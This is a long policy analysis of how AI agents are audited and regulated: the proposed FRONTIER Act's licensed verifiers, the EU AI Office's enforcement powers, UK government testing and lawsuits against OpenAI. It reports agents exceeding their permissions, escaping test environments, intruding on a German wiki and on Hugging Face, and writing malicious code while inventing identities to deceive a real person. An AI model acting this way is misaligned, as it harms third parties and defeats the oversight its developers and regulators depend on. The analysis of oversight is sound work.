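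However, the standard the IVO must apply is very loose. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. On a literal reading, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster counts as a $10 billion risk, so a model with $50 billion of anticipated benefits would pass. An IVO that put the chance at 10% would count a $100 billion risk and fail the same model. Nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to say which IVO is right, so a lenient one could defend its estimate honestly. The standard also doesn't account for who gains and who loses, although the developer and its customers may collect most of the benefits while strangers suffer much of the damage.

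The 72-hour rule covers theft of a model, loss of control over it, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophe. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day, so the rule would not have sped up disclosure if the 72 hours had started on 20 July. If they had started in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission, a report would have been due weeks earlier. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company could argue in good faith that an unauthorised connection does not qualify.

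### From a bad report to a suspended model

After an IVO's report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give the developer its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government that opinion and a summary of the report's key findings. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

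The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The developer could also go to court later. Breaking an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

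The July text is weaker on dangers that are serious but not imminent. It sets fines for a developer that withholds access or fails to respond to its IVO, but not clearly for one that responds without fixing the problem. The bill leaves the decision about when correction becomes mandatory to later regulations. Boeing's designees were worried about a sensor more than two years before the first crash, and an emergency power would probably not cover that kind of warning.

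An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives it a good reason to report problems in writing. But the bill also shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Under that rule, the women with PIP implants could not have recovered damages from a certifier that was only careless.

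The sponsors have a practical reason for the shield, since few auditors could survive or insure against a claim for a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cap on damages would address the same problem while still making a careless IVO pay something. The bill gives the developer no immunity.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. Congress could therefore replace the Illinois audit with a federal one before the first Illinois audit takes place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from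 an advocacy group, criticises this clause and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let members of the public report safety incidents in confidence, but an employee who knew only that the company had misled its IVO would have no incident to report.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The House has not passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress enacts it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Two changes would most improve the July text: having the government assign the IVO, and letting the Commerce Department order a repair before the danger becomes imminent.

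### Too few auditors, or too many to choose from

The idea of licensed private verifiers goes back at least to 2019, when Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In their scheme, the government sets the required results, such as an accident rate below some limit, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail. Private bodies can pay higher salaries than a ministry and change their methods without waiting for new legislation. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

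The scheme works best where bad results show up quickly. If a private regulator of delivery robots is lax, collisions will soon reveal it. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lax regulator so quickly. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance. The lax regulator still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰), and by then it may have attracted most of the clients. The government would therefore have to inspect the private regulators' work, which requires some of the expertise it hoped they would provide.

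At present the shortage of auditors is the more obvious problem. Fathom told Californian legislators in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. The bill it was sponsoring might therefore have brought it business. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the industry.

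More auditors would ease the shortage but make it easier to shop for a lenient one. Suppose a tenth of licensed auditors are lenient and companies can tell which. A company that can choose among n auditors finds at least one lenient one with probability

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each auditor independently has a 10% chance of being lenient, the chance that a developer can find at least one lenient auditor is 41% with five auditors and 88% with twenty. If the government assigned auditors at random, the chance of getting a lenient one would stay at 10% however many there were. Assignment therefore matters more as the market grows.

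Three other proposals address parts of the problem. In a January 2026 plan for auditing AI companies from the institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the level were published, a bank could see whether a developer's certificate rested on a brief visit or on months of deep access. A company could still choose a lenient auditor within a level, and the higher levels would need more of the experts who are already scarce.

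In 2022, Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies AI audits, and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board. It would accredit auditors and oversee their conduct, much as a public board has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. By rechecking a few of an auditor's files each year, an inspector can catch leniency that no client would report. The board would compete with auditors for the same experts, but it would need far fewer because it would check only a sample of the auditors' work.

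In a June 2026 framework quoted by the California Assembly committee, Anthropic called for government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Evaluators would also be largely free to publish their criticisms, apart from confidential information. These publication terms are more generous than those METR had accepted for its October review of Anthropic. But developers would still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator with secure funding may still want to keep its access.

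A government could combine these ideas with Gujarat's reforms fairly cheaply while there are only a few very large developers. With only two or three IVOs, the benefit would come mainly from taking the choice away from the developer rather than from assigning IVOs at random. An IVO that worked for several developers could also notice a weakness they shared, though it would probably overlook the same problems at each company.

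### What a yearly audit can catch

These audits all examine a company's procedures, records and controls. They do not approve individual agent actions, such as payments or prescriptions. An auditor who signs a report in March cannot know about an update in June, and has time to check only a sample from the past year.

Suppose the developer of the forty banks' model releases an update every week, and an auditor examines 10 of the year's 52. If the developer skipped its safety tests once, the auditor has a 19% chance of picking that update. If it skipped them five times, the chance of finding at least one is about 67%. An audit is therefore reasonably likely to expose repeated lapses but will probably miss a single one, and a single lapse was enough to cause Knight's losses. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would do somewhat better, since it would monitor the developer continuously. But it would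 have seven days to report that a change to a model had undermined its earlier conclusions, and the forty banks could send a lot of money to the wrong accounts in that time.

The IVO might not examine the forty-bank failure at all. The £400 million of misdirected payments is well under $1 billion, and an honest mistake by an agent is neither a cyberattack nor theft, so it would fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The duties also fall on developers, so nobody would audit the banks that gave the agents access to their customers' money. Legislators had reasons to start with the worst disasters and the richest companies, but most high-liability actions by agents will be smaller and happen at ordinary businesses.

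Sampling also depends on records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. The July text requires very large developers and their IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not expressly require anyone to keep logs of what the agents did. An auditor who arrives months after an incident could therefore confirm that the company had a rule for testing updates but have no way to find out whether anyone had followed it at the time.

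## A public regulator: the EU AI Office and the escaped agents

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, its officials in Brussels have been able to order the developer of an advanced AI model to hand over documents and open the model to inspection, with a fine if it refuses. The developer neither chooses nor pays these officials, and they don't have to wait for a market in private auditors to develop, as Illinois may have to.

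The EU AI Office's first big cases concern agents that got into other organisations' computers during tests. The AI Act exempts much of the research on models that are not yet on the market, but the Commission and some lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still applies when an agent escapes the experiment.

### From a request to a fine

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. The models' developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent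 impact. For the first year of these duties, the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

The new powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
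| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information it has must be insufficient, or it must be investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To request that a developer reduce a risk, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must first hear the developer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

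The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Inspectors may demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including access to the source code, the servers and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). They may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they tested, so the developer can't learn what the tests are and train the model to pass them. METR had no comparable powers at OpenAI.

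The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

Market restrictions, however, are of little use against a model the developer keeps to itself. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never intended to release. The model had no customers, so the Commission could not have recalled it from them. An order to reduce the risk would have been more useful, but such an order normally requires an evaluation first.

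For models within the Act's scope, these powers allow the kind of review expected of a regulator. None of the four articles requires the Commission to publish an evaluation, so publication is less certain. Much of the work may also stay informal. The European Commission says that private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers are the tool it prefers to use first, and that this did not change in August.

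The AI Office could examine the model that the forty banks share, but it might struggle to classify the failure as a systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but misreading a notice about an account number shows a lack of capability.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act states the duties of developers in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to comply, and most developers of the most advanced models have signed it.

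Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must have qualified independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate a model that poses systemic risk. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, this second exception could be important. The developer also chooses the evaluator, as in Illinois.

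The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm. A signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. Like the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, these deadlines do little to speed up a company that is slow to notice what its agents are doing.

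### A German wiki and a set of questions

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, thousands of OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages on a wiki used by German software developers, apparently to collect tips about the program they were running under. The agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it, and they got around both that restriction and the site's security. This account comes from The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

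The public learned of this from a report published on 4 September. Three days later, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report and that the two were in close contact. The German developers had no contract with OpenAI that let them demand an explanation, but a regulator could ask for one.

The AI Office had already sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models before the authorities. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Boeing's designees,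 whose questions about a single sensor in 2015 went no further than their colleagues, might have used such a channel.

On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for evaluating a model.

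Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the recipients. The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. An invited investigator who receives too little data can publish a complaint, as METR was prepared to do, while the AI Office can back its next request with a fine.

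The AI Office has not fined anyone so far. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, so either the two companies received a separate set after the August one, or the requests became public in October.

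By 6 December, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced any findings. METR had published its report on Hugging Face within about five weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission takes longer partly because it can impose a €600 million fine, so it has to give the company a fair hearing. For example, a developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

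### Does the Act cover an escaped experiment?

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the two clauses at issue. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the model is "placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped, and says the Act's drafters never envisaged such escapes. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that, although the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a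 laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and notes that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

The wording favours Scannell, at least on the tests themselves. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the developer has done with the model, and letting something escape does not put it on the market. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, support this reading. Recital 97, as quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exclusion to research aimed at a product, so it makes no difference that OpenAI is a business.

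The Commission has at least three other arguments.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data. Anthropic's misconfigured tests fit that definition poorly. They ran on the live internet against real organisations, but only by accident, because Anthropic believed it was running a simulation.

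The Act may also cover models that a company uses internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union". On this reading, the Act covers a model once staff start using it for ordinary work, unless its only purpose is scientific research. Testing before that point would stay exempt. The Act could therefore cover a model that writes a company's software every day, but not one whose hacking skills engineers are still measuring. Work done entirely in California might not count as use in the Union.

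The most promising argument is that the duty to assess risk begins before release. The Code of Practice asks developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's "entire" life, including development, and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. Pistillo treats this as separate from whether the Act covers internal models at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then penalise a company for how it managed the danger, perhaps including the 27 June decision to let OpenAI's test continue. The argument works best for a model intended for release and is weaker for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

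The companies could also object to the timing. All the known intrusions happened after the duties took effect but before the power to fine did, on 2 August 2026.

The exemption protects scientific freedom and spares developers from paperwork for every experiment. These are good reasons to exempt contained research, but they do not apply when a model gets into someone else's servers. The simplest solution would be to amend the Act so that the exemption ends when a model acts outside the developer's own systems without permission. Legislators elsewhere have addressed internal use more explicitly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, as Pistillo notes, and the FRONTIER Act would let the US government suspend a model that only its developer uses.

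### What the Act leaves to companies

The Act relies much more on companies when it regulates finished AI systems than when it regulates the models underneath them. Its strictest rules for finished systems apply to those classed as "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

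*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The developer must either build the safeguards into the system or specify what the customer must do. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. The customer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*.

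The article addresses several of the problems found in medicine, but it sets no minimum time for a review and does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. An insurer whose doctors signed refusals as quickly as Cigna's did could hardly claim that its oversight was effective, but somebody would have to check how long the reviews took to discover the problem.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026. The EU postponed both in amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS summarises in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

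Most developers of high-risk systems will also certify their own work. The developer checks its quality procedures and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and puts the CE mark on it. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly review some biometric systems and products that already needed outside assessment, including many medical devices. National authorities can inspect a system later, but customers may have used it for years by then.

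An agent that pays business invoices is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes lending to individuals but not making payments. The forty banks would still have to follow financial regulation, but Article 14 would not apply to their agents and no notified body would have to assess them.

### Government testers without a warrant

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models but has no statutory power to demand them. In August 2026 it published results from 122 runs of a fictional cybersecurity scenario in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and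 invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. No real-world harm resulted.

The figures don't show how many runs went wrong, since one run could include several unauthorised actions. We would also need the number of runs for each model to compare the two. But the tests exposed a kind of deception that a company might prefer to describe in its own words, and the institute named both developers.

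A state tester has some advantages over METR. Taxpayers fund it, so it needs neither fees nor donations, and it can work with the security services on subjects that a developer would hesitate to discuss with a private group. But as with METR, a developer that dislikes the results can stop giving it access to models before release. After the August findings, Anthropic said it would investigate with the institute, and OpenAI promised to help strengthen the shared rules for risky tests, though neither company was required to act.

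Public bodies that test AI agents need outside checks on their containment, just as private laboratories do. The institute itself said that some agents had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations", and a private laboratory that ran such a test could expect a letter from a regulator. The institute's openness about what happened is a good start.

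The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, test their models before and after release. In June 2025, the department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The new administration had changed what the government's testers would look for without any new evidence about the models.

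Either body would be more useful with the AI Office's powers, and the AI Office would benefit from their testing experience. The AI Act allows something similar, since the Commission can appoint outside experts and give them their own right of access.

### When should a public body do the audit?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, offer the fullest argument for dividing the work. It runs roughly as follows:

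1. Advanced AI could do severe and unpredictable harm to people who never agreed to the risk, so governments have a reason to intervene.
2. Auditors who share their clients' interests do poor audits. Public bodies and publicly appointed auditors are more independent, but can be slower and less flexible.
3. Independence matters most when an audit is "critical". An audit is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive.
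4. For less critical audits, efficiency matters more. The job should go to whoever has, or can build, the necessary staff, expertise and access.
5. Tests that need access to a model's internals are highly critical. Tests that use only its inputs and outputs are less so, and audits of management and security are already well established in other industries.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests that need internal access. Private auditors could do most of the rest under public supervision, perhaps with the authorities appointing a suitable firm from a pool.

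The third premise rests on case studies of nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields from aviation to company accounts. Public bodies were more involved where audits were more critical and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and officials supervise them.

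This shows how governments have divided the work, but not whether the division succeeds. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness. They assume that a system works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. Aviation is an awkward example for them after the 737 MAX, because whether an official sees the problem matters more than how much the official is "involved".

The fifth premise is the most doubtful. It makes sense for routine audits of management, such as checking that a developer trains its staff and keeps a register of risks. But after an accident, the most sensitive evidence often concerns management, as it did at OpenAI and Boeing, and a private auditor who depends on the company's goodwill is unlikely to get it. So investigating who knew what, and when, requires public powers at least as much as testing a model's internals does.

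The argument from market concentration is stronger. Suppose ten developers each release four advanced models a year, and each model takes five people two months to evaluate. That comes to 400 person-months, or about 33 people working all year, which a public body could employ. But if 10,000 businesses each run one agent, and each agent takes one person a week to check, the work would need more than 200 people all year. It would be sensible for officials to examine the few models on which everyone depends and for private auditors to check the many businesses that use them.

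### Forty people in Brussels

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of public employees for audits, though they call this a first approximation. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that before its powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The FAA had slightly more than 40 people to oversee Boeing alone, and it managed by delegating work.

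Under the assumptions above, evaluating every new model would occupy 33 of the 40, leaving seven to handle incident reports, dialogues with developers and any formal proceedings. The AI Office will therefore have to choose its cases, and developers will know that most of their models won't get a full inspection. Appointing outside experts would help, if enough are available.

Pay makes recruitment harder. An engineer who can test an advanced model can earn far more by building one, and the Commission can't match a developer's offer without breaking its own salary scales. Stein and colleagues suggest financing public auditors from a mix of taxes and industry fees. The fees need not compromise the auditors' independence if the companies under review can't withhold the money, as with Gujarat's common pool.

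Low pay also encourages people to move to the companies they used to inspect. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The same article sets no waiting period after the job, whereas Knight Capital's consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years. An expert who hopes to join a developer later has a reason to be lenient with it. But a strict ban on working for developers before or after the appointment might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

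Officials can come to share a developer's point of view without any job offer, just by dealing with the same people every week. The FAA's managers overruled their own specialists on Boeing's aircraft. The AI Office's preference for private dialogues carries a similar risk, particularly because the Commission can accept a developer's commitments, make them binding and close the matter. The whistleblower channel and the 60 outside experts offer some protection because they give the Office information that does not come from the developer's management.

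Political pressure may be the hardest problem. The AI Office is part of the Commission and lacks the NTSB's formal independence. Virkkunen's title is Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, so the politician in charge of regulating AI companies also has to help Europe build its own. That could make the Commission lenient towards a European developer or harsh towards an American one. Washington may press for leniency towards American developers. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies.

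The Court of Justice can correct a fine that is too high or too low. But if the Commission drops a case to avoid a trade dispute, the Court will have no fine to review.

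## Courts and insurers: review through claims for damages

A regulator may drop a case for political reasons, but victims can still sue. They can also use a lawsuit to obtain evidence that a company withheld from the investigators it invited. But a court can't act until somebody brings a claim, and the obvious claimant doesn't always want to. By October 2026, Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI over the July intrusion. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

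A non-profit and the state of California have gone to court instead.

### How a lawsuit examines an agent

An American civil case starts with a complaint, in which the claimant says what happened and which laws the defendant broke. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it would owe nothing even if every alleged fact were true. If the case continues, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. A party that destroys evidence risks penalties, and the judge may let the jury assume that the missing records were damaging. The judge can protect trade secrets by allowing only the lawyers and their experts to see them.

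If the unpaid subcontractor in the forty-bank example had a valid claim, its lawyers could ask for the agent's logs, the test results for the overnight update and the messages in which managers decided to send the update to all forty banks. They could also question those managers. An expert could run the old and new versions of the model on the same notices and tell the court whether the update had caused the misreading.

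The judge has no stake in the result but seldom knows much about AI. Each side hires its own experts, who have an obvious reason to favor the side that pays them. But each side's experts are also paid to find the other's mistakes, so their errors are somewhat more independent than those of Knight Capital's reviewers. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, though American judges rarely do.

The parties decide what the court examines. If nobody claims that the banks should have used different models, the judge has no reason to consider the question. The parties can also end the review at any time by settling, often on confidential terms, and most American civil cases end before trial.

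### Two lawsuits over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing someone to access them.

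Under a California law in force since January 2026, OpenAI can't escape liability by arguing that the agents "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and a court would have to decide whether an agent's reasoning counts as the company's knowledge. If it doesn't, the case may depend on what staff understood when they noticed agents getting onto the internet in May.

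LASST must also show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. This connects it only weakly to a break-in at another company, so a judge could dismiss the case without considering OpenAI's conduct. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and has not asked for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

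California doesn't have this problem, because its attorney general can sue on behalf of the public. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. METR had agreed to leave most of these subjects out of its August investigation.

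The state's experience so far also shows how slow compelled disclosure can be. The attorney general served a subpoena on 30 September. Six weeks later, the state complained that OpenAI had handed over only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. The state says OpenAI admitted during the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI's spokesperson said most of the cases it had identified were of low severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). A court could demand the records of all these cases and establish how serious they were.

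The evidence must also still exist when investigators need it. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general formally told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion, as Park reports on the news site Forkast.

California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The combined maximum is $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control is one violation, but $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack is one.

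For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order to change its practices could matter more than any money it had to pay. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, has asked a court for a temporary order stopping the company from building new models without independent guardrails. A judge who granted such an order would be creating an outside reviewer, much as the SEC's settlement did at Knight. But the judge would also have to decide what "independent" means and whether OpenAI was complying, possibly for years.

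### Whom Americans can sue

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so claimants rely mostly on state law. They can sue the developer that made an agent, the deployer that put it to use, or both. Florida's case against OpenAI combines consumer protection law with negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Lawyers list several grounds partly because it is unclear which ones the courts will accept.

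A claim against the deployer is often simpler because a bank's customer, for example, can point to a contract and need not explain how the model works. But deployers write many of these contracts. JPMorgan's leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Claims against developers raise the question of whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury examined the design. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a similar dispute over free speech, in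 a lawsuit against OpenAI by a widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University. The free-speech defence should be weaker for an agent that moves money or enters a server, because the claim is about an action rather than speech.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply it, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply security updates, as long as they control the software.

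The directive's rules on evidence make courts much better at reviewing AI agents. Suppose a clinic in Munich uses an agent to renew prescriptions, the agent renews a drug that a hospital had stopped, and the patient ends up in intensive care. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the agent's manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets.

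If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Chambers' *Defective by design* explains that the court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

A further presumption covers products too complicated for an outsider to understand. Even if the manufacturer hands over everything, the patient might still be unable to prove why the agent renewed the drug. If the proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. It seems fair to put this burden on the manufacturer, since it can run the model again and examine its records.

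The directive covers much less than its definition of a product suggests. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes and purely financial loss. The subcontractor in the forty-bank example could not claim, because it is a company and its loss was purely financial. Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is also a company, and OpenAI never put the main model behind the attack on the market. None of the incidents that have caused so much concern about agents in 2026 would obviously give the main victim a claim under the directive.

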